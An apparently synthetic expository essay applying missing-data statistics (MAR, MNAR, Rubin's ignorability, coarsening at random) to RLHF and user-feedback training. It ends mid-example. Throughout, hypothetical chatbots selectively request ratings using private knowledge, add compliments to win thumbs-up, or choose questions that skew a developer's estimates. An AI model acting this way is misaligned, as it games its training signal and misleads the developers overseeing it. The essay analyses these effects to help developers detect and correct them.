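# When an AI system influences the feedback it learns from: selection, missing data and ignorability

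## Learning preferences from feedback, and how data go missing

Developers train AI systems on human judgements because many of the qualities they want, such as clarity and tact, are hard to write down as rules. Most people can still pick the clearer of two summaries. A training set contains only a tiny fraction of the judgements people could have made, and the AI being trained has some influence over which ones. It writes the outputs that people judge, and it may also affect who responds, what evaluators see and how they interpret it. Since the 1970s, statisticians have studied the closely related problem of missing data, which is how to draw conclusions about a full table of values when some process has left many of the cells blank, perhaps omitting some kinds of values more often than others.

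### The training loop

The standard method for learning human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes its basic form in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number predicting how good a person would judge the response to be. Then they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher numbers from the reward model.

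The preferences often come from paid evaluators who compare two responses to the same prompt, sometimes on a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers mostly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response won. Some feedback rates a single response instead. Many consumer products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and developers can train on the clicks. In a May 2025 explanation of what had gone wrong with the previous month's ChatGPT update, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

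A winner and a loser are not yet a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a reward r and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) = 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73, so an evaluator should pick A roughly 73 times in 100. A gap of zero makes the two choices equally likely, and a gap of 2 raises the figure to 88. The formula also gives the gap from the choices. If 75 evaluators in 100 choose A, the gap must be ln 3, or about 1.1.

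*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, concludes that comparisons can identify only differences in reward, not its absolute level. Rewards of 12 and 11 for two answers would predict the same choices as rewards of 2 and 1. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) adds that the constant can differ for every prompt without changing any prediction, which leaves open how a good answer to one prompt ranks against a good answer to another.

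Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Each recorded comparison adds a penalty of −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). If response A has a reward of 2 and response B has a reward of 1, picking A adds 0.31 and picking B adds 1.31, so the surprising choice has a larger effect on the parameters. A comparison that nobody made adds nothing. The reward model still scores the responses in that comparison, but only by extrapolating from the comparisons people did make.

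The final step raises the average reward of the language model's responses, minus a penalty for differing from the model it started as. Liu and colleagues write the penalty as a constant τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Without the penalty, the language model can drift towards outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly.

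The process can then repeat. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses one fixed set of comparisons, from online RLHF, in which developers collect new comparisons as training proceeds. According to Lambert, practitioners generally assume that the best comparisons are between outputs of the current model or a close relative. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. When developers collect data this way, each new model generates the next batch of outputs for people to judge. AI judges now supply a good part of the preference data that only people could supply a few years ago, though the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

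The feedback channel is the whole process that leads from an AI's behaviour to a rating or comparison in the training set. The target preference is the judgement that developers want the model to learn, and it may not match the feedback they receive. For example, a developer may care whether a user got sound advice but receive only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### The table behind the data

The same difficulty arose earlier with recommender systems, and *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) describes it perhaps most clearly. One table has a row for every person and a column for every film, and each cell holds the rating that person would give that film. A second table of the same shape has a 1 where the system recorded the rating and a 0 where it did not. For a chatbot, the columns are responses or pairs of responses, and the cells of the first table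 hold people's verdicts on them. The feedback process determines which cells of the second table contain a 1. Statisticians call this process the missingness mechanism.

People mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, so low ratings are scarce in the data. To see how misleading this can be, Schnabel and colleagues took a data set in which they knew every rating and revealed about 5 per cent of it, in proportions that mimicked real rating habits. They then scored two sets of predictions. Both wrongly predicted five stars for the same number of ratings, but the true ratings were one star in the first set and four stars in the second. Over the full data set, the average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Over the revealed ratings, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse set appeared to have about a sixteenth of the other's error.

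The picture assumes that each cell has a value before anyone looks. In *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state explicitly that the underlying value is well defined whether or not the analyst observes it, and that the analyst gets either that value or a blank. This assumption seems safe enough when the value records whether a program ran, but it is weaker when the value records which of two poems someone prefers, because the person may have no preference until asked.

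Blanks can also be hard to recognise. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies signals such as copying a chatbot's reply. It models the signal as Y = Y* × T, where Y* is 1 if the user liked the reply and T is 1 if the user acts on such feelings. A copy therefore implies that the user liked the reply, but the absence of a copy could mean either that the user disliked it or that they liked it and didn't copy it. People often copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy conversational replies, even ones they enjoy. With data like these, the second table, the one of ones and zeros, also has missing entries.

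### Three kinds of missingness

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused data to be missing. The field's vocabulary grew out of that paper, but one of the three standard terms, "missing completely at random", came later. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that Rubin's paper does not contain it.

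A made-up example shows how the three kinds differ. A chatbot gives 1,000 answers, half to coding questions and half in open conversation. If every user gave a rating, 80 per cent of the coding answers and 60 per cent of the conversational ones would get a thumbs-up, or 70 per cent overall.

Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the data. Stef van Buuren's textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale with a flat battery. For a chatbot, the equivalent is an app that picks a tenth of all answers at random and gets a rating for each.

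Data are missing at random (MAR) when, given what the record does contain, the chance of this pattern of gaps does not depend on the missing values themselves. In symbols, with R for the pattern of ones and zeros:

P(R = r | all values) = P(R = r | the values observed under r), for every pattern r that can occur

Seaman and colleagues call this "everywhere MAR" because it covers every pattern of missing data that might have arisen, whereas Rubin's definition concerned only the pattern that did. "Missing at random" is an unfortunate name, since the gaps may be far from random in the everyday sense. Suppose coding users rate a fifth of their answers and conversational users rate a twentieth, whether or not they are satisfied, and the app logs the type of task for every answer. The data are then MAR, because the chance that a rating is missing depends only on the type of task, which is recorded.

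Data are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance that an answer is missing depends on the answer itself, even after accounting for all the recorded data. This happens in opinion polls if people with weaker opinions respond less often. It would happen with the chatbot if, on every task, satisfied users rated one answer in twenty and dissatisfied users rated one in five.

| | Ratings on record | Positive, coding | Positive, conversation | Positive, all ratings |
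|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,000 | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| MCAR | 100 | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| MAR | 125 | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| MNAR | 95 | 50% | 27% | 37% |

Under MAR, the overall figure is wrong but the figures for each task are right, and weighting them by the known number of answers of each type recovers the 70 per cent. Splitting by task does not correct the MNAR figures. We would also expect twenty thumbs up and twenty thumbs down from 500 coding answers if only half the users were satisfied and everyone rated 8 per cent of the time, so telling the two situations apart requires knowledge from outside the table.

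Whether data are MAR also depends on which variables are recorded. If the app in the MAR example stopped logging the type of task, the ratings would include about 14 per cent of the satisfied users and 10 per cent of the dissatisfied ones, and no recorded variable would explain the difference. The data would then be MNAR, even though users behaved exactly as before. The preference data available for analysis typically include the prompt, the candidate responses and the label, but detailed logs of how tasks reached evaluators are often missing, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) observes. The data may therefore be MNAR for an outside analyst but not for the company that collected them. Extra variables do not always help, because even a fully recorded one can create a violation of MAR that would not otherwise have occurred, as Mathur and colleagues show.

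MNAR is probably the normal case for ratings that people volunteer. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, surveyed users of an online radio service, many of whom believed their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. The researchers also had users rate randomly chosen songs, and those ratings had markedly different properties from the ratings of songs users had picked themselves.

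### Propensities and potential answers

The propensity of a judgement is the probability that someone requests it and it is recorded. If an app requests a rating after one answer in ten, and three in ten users who see the request give one, the propensity is 0.03. Developers who control the whole selection know the propensity because they set the probabilities. When users decide what to rate, developers have to estimate it.

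Propensity estimates usually rely on recorded features. *StableDR* (2022), a paper on recommender systems, defines the propensity as the chance of a rating given the features of the user and the item. Such a propensity can be correct on average and still hide how the chance of a rating depends on the user's satisfaction. In the MNAR example, the propensity for coding answers is 8 per cent, which combines 5 per cent for satisfied users with 20 per cent for dissatisfied ones. A propensity of zero is a different problem, because collecting more data will never supply the missing feedback. This is routine with language, where almost every possible response goes unjudged. A reward model can cover the unjudged responses only if they share relevant features, such as tone or accuracy, with responses that people did judge.

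A potential answer is the answer a person would give if the AI behaved in a specified way, whether or not it did. The idea comes from the analysis of experiments, where a patient has one outcome with the drug and another without it, and the doctor sees only one of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply it to preference data by treating the prompt and the two responses as the treatment and the evaluator's choice as the outcome. Each person has a choice for every pair that might be shown, but the record contains only the choice for the pair that was shown, so the other choices are missing data in the ordinary sense.

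Potential answers allow a person's verdict to depend on how the AI behaves, which a single table of verdicts does not. A user who asks about a contract might give a thumbs-up to a confident summary and a thumbs-down to an equally accurate one that lists uncertainties. The verdict can also depend on behaviour beyond the text of the response, such as whether the AI asked for a rating or which files it displayed. One person may therefore have several potential answers about the same piece of work, and the developer has to decide which of them is the target preference.

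An AI under training can touch the feedback channel at four points:

- the questions: which outputs, or pairs of outputs, come up for judgement;
- the respondents: which people give a judgement and which stay silent;
- the evidence shown: how much of what the AI did is visible to the evaluator;
- the answers: what a person replies when the question comes.

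## When the process that produced the feedback can be ignored

An AI can affect which judgements a developer collects without distorting what the developer learns from them. In the earlier MAR example, coding users rated more of the answers they received than conversational users did, but the satisfaction figure for each task was still right. Rubin worked out general conditions under which an analyst can fit a model to the recorded data and leave out the process that selected them. When those conditions hold, statisticians call the process ignorable.

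### Rubin's result

The derivation starts with two models. The first gives the probability of a set of answers y, and its parameters θ (theta) describe people's preferences. The second gives the probability of a pattern r of recorded and missing answers, and its parameters φ (phi) describe the feedback process. Multiplying them gives the probability of the answers and the pattern together:

P(y, r) = f(y | θ) × g(r | y, φ)

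A developer cannot evaluate this expression, because some of the answers in y are missing. Write y_obs for the answers on record and y_mis for the rest. The probability of what the developer did see is a sum over every set of values the missing answers could have had:

L(θ, φ) = Σ f(y_obs, y_mis | θ) × g(r | y_obs, y_mis, φ), summed over y_mis

This is the full likelihood, which measures how probable each choice of θ and φ makes the data. If the data are MAR, g has the same value whatever the missing answers are. It is then a constant within the sum and can move outside it:

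L(θ, φ) = g(r | y_obs, φ) × Σ f(y_obs, y_mis | θ) = g(r | y_obs, φ) × f(y_obs | θ)

The preferences now appear only in the second factor and the feedback process only in the first. However, the first factor could still tell us something about θ if φ and θ were linked. Rubin's other condition, distinctness, rules this out. For likelihood inference it means that any value of φ can go with any value of θ. Bayesian inference also needs the two to be independent in the prior, the distribution that expresses what the analyst believed before seeing the data. The posterior, which expresses the analyst's beliefs afterwards, is then

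p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) × f(y_obs | θ) × ∫ p(φ) g(r | y_obs, φ) dφ

The integral has the same value for every θ, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one, and the developer gets the same posterior without it.

Take 500 coding answers, of which 80 got a thumbs-up, 20 got a thumbs-down and 400 got no rating. Let θ be the share of satisfied users and φ the chance that any user leaves a rating. A thumbs-up has probability θφ and a thumbs-down (1 − θ)φ. A missing rating has probability θ(1 − φ) + (1 − θ)(1 − φ), which is just 1 − φ. The likelihood is therefore

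θ^80 (1 − θ)^20 × φ^100 (1 − φ)^400

and it peaks at θ = 0.8 whatever φ is.

If satisfied users leave a rating with probability a and dissatisfied users with probability b, a missing rating has probability 1 − θa − (1 − θ)b. Because this contains θ, the likelihood no longer splits into separate factors for θ and the rating probabilities. In the earlier MNAR example, the coding answers got 20 thumbs up, 20 thumbs down and 460 blanks. The likelihood depends only on the products θa and (1 − θ)b, and the best fit sets both to 0.04. An 80 per cent satisfaction rate gives this fit when a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, but any other rate from 4 to 96 per cent fits equally well with suitable values of a and b.

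The operator of a real chatbot is in the same position. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), which presents a method for estimating chatbot quality, notes that a feedback dashboard shows only these two products. If 5 per cent of interactions get a thumbs-up, it could be that about 70 per cent of users are satisfied and 7 per cent of those respond, or that about 30 per cent are satisfied and 17 per cent of those respond.

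Rubin described MAR and distinctness as the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the process "always leads to correct inferences". In *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference*, Galati (2019) argues that "correct" means only that the analyst is using the right likelihood for the chosen model. The model itself may still be poor. For example, the Bradley-Terry formula may misdescribe how people choose between two responses even when the feedback process is ignorable.

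The theorem also concerns an assumed model of the feedback process, as Seaman and colleagues stress, and the real process may be different. Galati therefore restates it in terms of the real process. If that process is MAR and the analyst has no link between θ and φ to impose, then maximising f(y_obs | θ) is equivalent to using the true g, even though g is unknown. This version is probably more useful for AI feedback, since a developer can rarely write down the rule that determines which judgements a large language model prompts.

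### One data set or many

Likelihood and Bayesian inference draw conclusions about θ from the data in hand. They need MAR to hold only for the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, a condition Seaman and colleagues call "realised MAR". Repeated-sampling (frequentist) inference, which includes confidence intervals, describes how a method would perform over many data sets that the same process might have produced. It needs MAR to hold for every possible pattern of gaps, a condition known as "everywhere MAR". Mealli and Rubin (2015), in *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*, call this "missing always at random".

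The two definitions can lead to different classifications of a data set even when no values are missing. Seaman and colleagues recount an exchange about such a data set between two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, who were each right by the definition they used. Heitjan described the data as MAR. Diggle replied that they were not, because the chance of recording a value depended on the value itself, and values could have been missing even though none were.

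Suppose half of a chatbot's users are satisfied. Satisfied users always leave a rating, and dissatisfied users do so half the time. One day ten people use the chatbot and all ten leave a rating. No rating is missing, so a likelihood analysis of that day can ignore the feedback process. Over many days, though, two-thirds of the recorded ratings will be positive, so a developer who reports the share of positive ratings every day will overstate satisfaction on average.

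For repeated-sampling inference in general, Rubin required MAR and also that the observed data be "observed at random". Together the two conditions amount to MCAR for the pattern that occurred. Seaman and colleagues show that likelihood-based estimates and intervals require less, only everywhere MAR and distinctness. They caution that standard errors should be calculated from the curvature of the likelihood for the actual data. If the calculation leaves out the feedback process, the usual alternative, the expected curvature, is safe only under MCAR.

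AI developers will usually need the everywhere version, because they fit reward models to successive batches of feedback and want a procedure that works on batches they have not yet collected.

### Four conditions on an AI

Statisticians developed this theory largely for surveys and medical studies, in which the process that leaves the gaps is not itself learning from the data. Applying the theory to an AI under training takes some further reasoning, and the list below is an extension of the published results and not a theorem from them. If the reward model is adequate, a developer can ignore the feedback process and still learn the target preference when:

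1. what the AI selects depends only on data that the learner also records, apart from pure chance;
2. the AI's policy, meaning the rule that determines its actions, carries no private information about the person's values;
3. every kind of output that matters has some chance of receiving a recorded judgement (overlap);
4. the recorded answer is the same as the target answer.

"The learner" here is the procedure that fits the reward model. The first two conditions are Rubin's MAR and distinctness, restated for an AI. Overlap comes from causal inference, and the requirement that answers match the target comes from measurement theory.

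The AI can still be very selective under the requirement of a shared record. It can ask a second question because of the reply to the first, as long as that reply is in the training data. Farewell, Daniel and Seaman (2018), in *Missing at random*, express MAR for answers that arrive in order. The chance that recording stops after m answers may depend on those m answers but not on any later ones. *Likelihood inference for incompletely observed stochastic processes* gives a similar rule for processes that run continuously in time, where the decision to observe at each moment depends only on what the analyst has observed so far.

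Ignoring the process can cause errors when the AI influences feedback using information that the training set leaves out. For example, a chatbot might remember last week's conversation with a user, or react to how quickly the user types, and request a rating only when these signals suggest it will be good. The developer could fix this by logging the same signals, but this may be hard in practice, since preference data sets often lack even task-routing logs.

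Rubin's theorem does not require overlap. Suppose a chatbot never requests ratings for poems, in an app that logs the type of every task. Whether a rating is missing then depends only on the task type, so the data are MAR and the likelihood is correct, but it contains no information about poems. A Bayesian with a separate parameter for poems would keep their prior beliefs about it, and a reward model that shares parameters across tasks would extrapolate from people's opinions of code. Galati gives a sufficient condition for avoiding this problem. If θ is identifiable from complete data, it is still identifiable when some data are missing, provided that every possible set of answers has some chance of being recorded in full. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar include a form of overlap among their causal assumptions for preference learning.

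Classical missing-data theory has no counterpart to the fourth condition, because it treats each value as either missing or correct. Even its extension to "coarsened" data, in which the analyst knows only that a value lies in some range, assumes that the range contains the true value. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, all of them rate it, and 700 are satisfied. The chatbot ends each reply with a compliment, which leads 30 of the 300 dissatisfied users to click thumbs-up. No data are missing and overlap is complete, but the 730 recorded thumbs-up put satisfaction at 73%, three percentage points too high.

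*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* says that the standard method treats disagreement among evaluators as noise around a fixed preference function. Such noise averages out as ratings accumulate, but more ratings would not remove the effect of the compliments, because they always push in the same direction.

The target answer may also be hard to define. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that evaluators' responses often express no genuine preference, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine the responses. The paper distinguishes people who disagree from people who have no preference. A developer could still compare the answers that people with no preference give under different behaviours of the AI, but none of those answers is obviously the right one.

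### Knowing the answer and knowing the person

An AI's private knowledge may let it predict how a person will answer a particular question, or it may cover only what the person generally values.

Suppose a chatbot does two pieces of work for each user but can request a rating of only one. Each piece has a 60 per cent chance of pleasing the user, independently of the other. The chatbot can tell from signals outside the record which pieces the user likes, and it asks about one of those whenever it can. It gets a thumbs-down only if the user dislikes both, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. About 84 per cent of the recorded ratings are therefore positive, and as more users are added, the estimated chance of pleasing a user converges on 84 per cent instead of the true 60.

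These data are not MAR, because the probability that an answer is missing depends on what that answer would have been. Suppose the chatbot asks about the first piece and gets a thumbs-up. It was certain to ask about the first piece if the user disliked the second, but had only an even chance of doing so if the user liked both. A developer who knew this rule could still recover the true value, θ = 0.6, by solving 1 − (1 − θ)² = 0.84, but that means modelling the feedback process rather than ignoring it.

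Now suppose an AI cannot predict particular answers but has a private history that identifies each user's type. Half of users are enthusiasts for blunt criticism and give a blunt reply a thumbs-up 80 per cent of the time. The other half are sceptics and do so 40 per cent of the time. The AI always asks for a rating of the first blunt reply. It asks for a rating of the second with probability 0.9 for enthusiasts and 0.3 for sceptics.

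Given the type of person, the AI's decision to ask has nothing to do with what the answer would be. For an analyst studying one person, with θ standing for that person's values, the data are therefore MAR. But φ is now a function of θ, which we can write as h(θ), and the likelihood becomes

L(θ) = f(y_obs | θ) × g(r | y_obs, h(θ))

Ignoring the feedback process means dropping the second factor, which contains information about θ. Suppose a user gives the first reply a thumbs-up and the AI does not ask about the second. From the rating alone, the chance that this user is an enthusiast is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67 per cent. If we include the AI's decision not to ask, the weights become 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for an enthusiast and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for a sceptic, and the chance falls to 22 per cent. Only 22 in 100 users with this record would be enthusiasts, so a posterior of 67 per cent is badly miscalibrated.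 The decision not to ask is stronger evidence than a rating, because it is seven times as likely with a sceptic as with an enthusiast, while a thumbs-down is only three times as likely.

The estimate can still be consistent, meaning that it approaches the truth as data accumulate. Little and Zangeneh (2013), in *Missing at Random and Ignorability for Inferences About Subsets of Parameters*, explain that likelihood inference that ignores the process is valid under MAR without distinctness, but not fully efficient. An enthusiast gives a thumbs-up 80 per cent of the time whether or not the AI chooses to ask, so the recorded ratings are a fair sample of that person's opinions. After a hundred ratings, the developer could hardly mistake an enthusiast for a sceptic, and the miscalibration would have almost disappeared.

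A developer could also try to use the information in the AI's choices. In one method Galati describes, the developer estimates φ from the pattern of gaps, then uses the known link between φ and θ to narrow the range of θ. This requires a correct model of the link. Little and Zangeneh think the simplicity of leaving the process out is often worth the lost information.

Consistency requires repeated ratings from the same person and a model with separate parameters for each person. Ordinary RLHF may not meet these conditions. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard preference model assumes that all evaluators share one underlying preference mechanism. If the developer pools everyone's ratings of the second blunt reply, 70 per cent of the recorded ratings are positive, because enthusiasts are three times as likely as sceptics to be asked. Only 60 per cent would be positive if the AI asked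 everyone, and adding more users will not close this gap.

Once the model leaves out the types, the pooled data are no longer MAR, even though the AI behaves exactly as before, because whether an answer is missing now depends on what it would have been. Among users who liked the first reply, the AI skips the second question for 22 per cent of those who would have given a thumbs-up and 46 per cent of those who would have given a thumbs-down. Knowledge of a person's general values therefore reduces only efficiency and calibration in a model of that person, but it biases a model of the whole population.

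The two kinds of knowledge also become harder to tell apart as people become more predictable. If enthusiasts liked every blunt reply and sceptics liked none, knowing someone's type would mean knowing all their answers. An AI that models its users well might move towards this case, at least on questions where people's values largely determine their answers.

### When the conditions are not necessary

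Rubin's conditions are sufficient, but an analyst can sometimes ignore the feedback process even when those conditions fail. *Missing at Random, Likelihood Ignorability and Model Completeness* (Lu and Copas, 2004) shows, however, that if the parameters are distinct and the model of the answers is "complete", repeated-sampling inference from the likelihood can ignore the process only if the process is MAR. A model is complete if the only function of the data that averages to zero under every value of θ is zero itself. Loosely, a complete model doesn't build in fixed relations that make some of the data redundant.

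Their counterexample has two measurements, and the average of the first is always exactly twice the average of the second. They are correlated in such a way that, once the analyst has the first, the second adds no information about θ, so it doesn't matter why the second is missing. Feedback will rarely have this structure. For a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down with an unknown probability and no other recorded variables, the model is complete, and Lu and Copas's result means that the data must be MCAR for the missingness to be ignorable. The developer is therefore relying on satisfied and dissatisfied users leaving ratings at the same rate within one type of task.

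Little and Zangeneh describe exceptions that are more likely to be useful, including one that relies on information from another source. Suppose an app logs the type of task only when a user leaves a rating, and coding users leave ratings more often. The data are MNAR, because the chance of a rating depends on the task type, which is missing for every unrated answer. But if billing records show that half of all answers were about code, the developer can use the ratings to calculate separate satisfaction rates for coding and other tasks, then average the two without modelling the feedback process.

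Other exceptions apply to only some of the parameters. If an app runs every program that a chatbot writes but asks only some users for their opinion, the developer can still learn how often the programs work, even if the opinions collected are distorted. Little and Zangeneh also consider clinical trials in which dropout depends on a patient's outcome but not on the treatment received. The estimate of the average outcome for each treatment is then biased, but the estimate of the odds ratio between treatments is not.

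The same reasoning applies to two versions of a chatbot. Suppose the new version satisfies 80 per cent of users and the old one 60 per cent. Under both, satisfied users leave a rating 5 per cent of the time and dissatisfied users 20 per cent of the time. The recorded ratings are 50 per cent positive for the new version and 27 per cent for the old, and both figures are far too low. However, the true odds of satisfaction are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, and their ratio, 2.7, is the same in the recorded ratings. The ratio is correct because the two versions have the same effect on who responds. If the new version also discouraged complaints, so that its dissatisfied users left a rating only 10 per cent of the time, the recorded ratio would double to 5.3 even though user satisfaction had not changed.

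## When the AI chooses which questions are asked

Systems that learn preferences often choose their own questions, which is called active learning, because they can learn as much from a few well-chosen questions as from many random ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot arm that learns how a person wants it to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop and a bystander. The person first demonstrates the task. The robot then works out which aspects the person neglected in the demonstrations, such as the robot's distance from people, and asks the person to choose between pairs of movements that differ in those aspects. In simulations, this method beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few.

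### Choosing questions from the record

Each question the robot asks depends on the answers it has already had. Merker and colleagues still calculate the posterior as though someone had fixed the questions in advance, by multiplying the prior by the probability of each answer. To see why they can do this, let w stand for the person's preferences, Q_i for the i-th question and a_i for the answer to it. The probability of the whole log is

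P(log | w) = Π c(Q_i | log before i) × P(a_i | Q_i, w), multiplied over all questions i

The factor c is the system's rule for choosing the next question. Because the rule uses only the log, c has the same value for every w and cancels from the posterior. This holds however complex the rule is, even if it picks the question predicted, from the log alone, to bring the most flattering answer. The calculation still assumes that P(a_i | Q_i, w) is right, which it may not be if the wording of a question changes the answer.

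Simpler summaries of the same data can still be biased, as the overall satisfaction figure was in the earlier MAR example. If an app asks about tone mostly after a user has called a reply inaccurate, and such users also tend to dislike the tone, the recorded answers about tone will be too negative on average. Modeling both answers together can correct this bias.

Chen and Al Kontar (2025), in *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies*, study this kind of data in settings such as a factory that tests bolts and chooses each test based on earlier results. They classify the gaps as MAR and warn that careless handling of them can bias estimates. They also prove that the gaps slow learning. Over T bolts, the total loss from imperfect decisions must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), whereas in standard problems, where the system sees the reward of every decision, it can grow as slowly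 as the square root of T. For a million bolts, that is 10,000 against 1,000, ignoring constants. Running every test on an initial batch and then settling on a policy achieves the T^(2/3) rate. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to ask a first group of users every question.

### Choosing questions with private knowledge

In the Monty Hall problem, a game show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat. The host's choice of door also carries information, so the two closed doors are usually not equally likely to hide the car, although many people conclude that they are.

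The same thing can happen with values. A developer wants to know whether a user cares most about accuracy (A), brevity (B) or warmth (C) in a chatbot's replies. The three are equally likely, and the developer's working guess is A. The chatbot already has the answer from conversations that are not in the training data. It asks one recorded question, which is never about the working guess or the value the user cares most about. If the user cares most about A, the chatbot can ask about B or C, and it asks about C with probability q.

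| True value | Starting probability | Chance of asking "Is it B?" | Chance of asking "Is it C?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1 − q | q |
| B | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

The chatbot asks "Is it C?" and the user truthfully replies "no". The probability that the user cares most about accuracy is now

P(A | C ruled out) = (1/3 × q) / (1/3 × q + 1/3 × 1) = q / (1 + q)

Naive updating deletes C and rescales the remaining probabilities, which gives A a probability of 1/2. That is correct only if q = 1. If the chatbot tosses a coin to choose between B and C when A is true, the correct figure is 1/3, and if it never asks about C in that case, the figure is zero. Even when q = 1, naive updating is correct only for this log, in which C was ruled out. If the chatbot had ruled out B instead, the answer would have to be C, but naive updating would still give A a probability of 1/2.

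A chatbot that knows nothing about the user and tosses a coin to choose between the two questions could produce exactly the same log, but naive updating would then be correct. The developer therefore can't tell from the question and answer alone how to update. In missing-data terms, the missing value is the reply to "Is it B?". The knowing chatbot is certain to ask about C if that reply would have been "yes", but might not if it would have been "no", so the data are not MAR.

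Data from more users would make the developer more confident without correcting the error. Suppose the chatbot does this with thousands of people, a third of whom hold each value. Every log is compatible with A, since the chatbot never asks about it. If the developer ignores the feedback process and estimates the share of users with each value, the likelihood is highest when all of them care most about accuracy. The developer therefore estimates that share at 100 per cent instead of 33 per cent, even though every recorded answer is true.

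Naive updating works under a condition called coarsening at random (CAR), which extends MAR to messages that narrow down the truth without fully revealing it. If U is the set of possibilities that a message leaves open, CAR requires that

P(message U | x) = P(message U | x′) for all possibilities x and x′ in U

Ruling out C leaves A and B. The table gives the probability of that message as q under A and 1 under B, so CAR requires q = 1. Ruling out B leaves A and C, and CAR then requires q = 0, so no chatbot can satisfy CAR for both messages.

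Grünwald and Halpern (2002) show in *Updating Probabilities* that CAR holds rather rarely. It is guaranteed only when no possibility can give rise to more than one message. If there are two possible messages and both sometimes occur, CAR fails for at least one of them unless the chance that the truth is compatible with both is exactly zero or one. In the example, that chance is 1/3, the probability of A.

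Suppose instead that the chatbot can also rule out the working guess, which gives it three possible messages, and that it rules out each of the two wrong values with equal probability. Each message then has a probability of one half under both of the values it leaves open, so CAR holds and naive updating is right. Naive updating fails in the original example because the chatbot both uses private knowledge and never tests the value that the developer already favours.

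Grünwald and Halpern also describe a harmless arrangement that is common in practice. Someone picks a sensor without regard to the truth, and the sensor then reports which of several non-overlapping groups contains the truth. A preference question such as "Do you care most about warmth?" can work this way, since it splits the possible values into two groups and the answer shows which group the person's values are in. CAR holds if the choice of question didn't depend on anything about the person beyond what the learner already has on record.

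### Updating when the feedback process is unknown

A developer who suspects private knowledge but doesn't know q could guess it, or could look for an answer that works reasonably well for every q. *Robust Probability Updating* (Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) takes the second approach. It treats the problem as a game in which a sender, who must be truthful, chooses messages to make the receiver's predictions as bad as possible, while the receiver chooses predictions to limit how bad they can be. One way to score a prediction is logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome.

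For the Monty Hall problem, the best defence is to give the favoured option a probability of 1/3 and the other remaining option 2/3. In the chatbot example, the expected loss is then

1/3 × ln 3 + 2/3 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.64

whatever q is. Naive updating has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, again whatever q is, so here the cautious rule is always better. It does cost something compared with knowing the process. A developer who knew that q = 1 could get the expected loss down to 0.46.

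In another of their examples, someone throws a fair die and reports either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. If the report is {1, 2, 3, 4}, naive updating gives each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. The worst-case rule gives 1 and 2 a probability of 1/3 each, and 3 and 4 a probability of 1/6 each. A 3 is compatible with both reports, so its probability stays at 1/6, just as the probability of A stays the same in the chatbot example.

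Van Ommen and colleagues accept that real senders rarely try to be as unhelpful as possible. A company may want to look good, and some "senders" are unknown processes. The guarantee holds for any sender, as long as the messages are true and the receiver knows the starting probabilities and every message that could have been sent. Knowing every possible message is the hardest requirement to meet for AI feedback. Grünwald and Halpern point out that people often realise what a source might have said only after hearing what it did say, and a language model can ask almost anything. The rule is probably most useful when a developer restricts the AI to a fixed set of questions. It is also somewhat arbitrary, since different ways of scoring predictions can lead to different answers even in games very similar to Monty Hall.

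### Averages of adaptively collected ratings

A developer can log everything that influenced the choice of questions and still misread the average ratings. Suppose a chatbot can reply in two styles, and any reply in either style has an even chance of pleasing the user. In each session it tries each style once, then uses the better-rated style for a third reply, choosing style 1 if there is a tie. The user rates all three replies.

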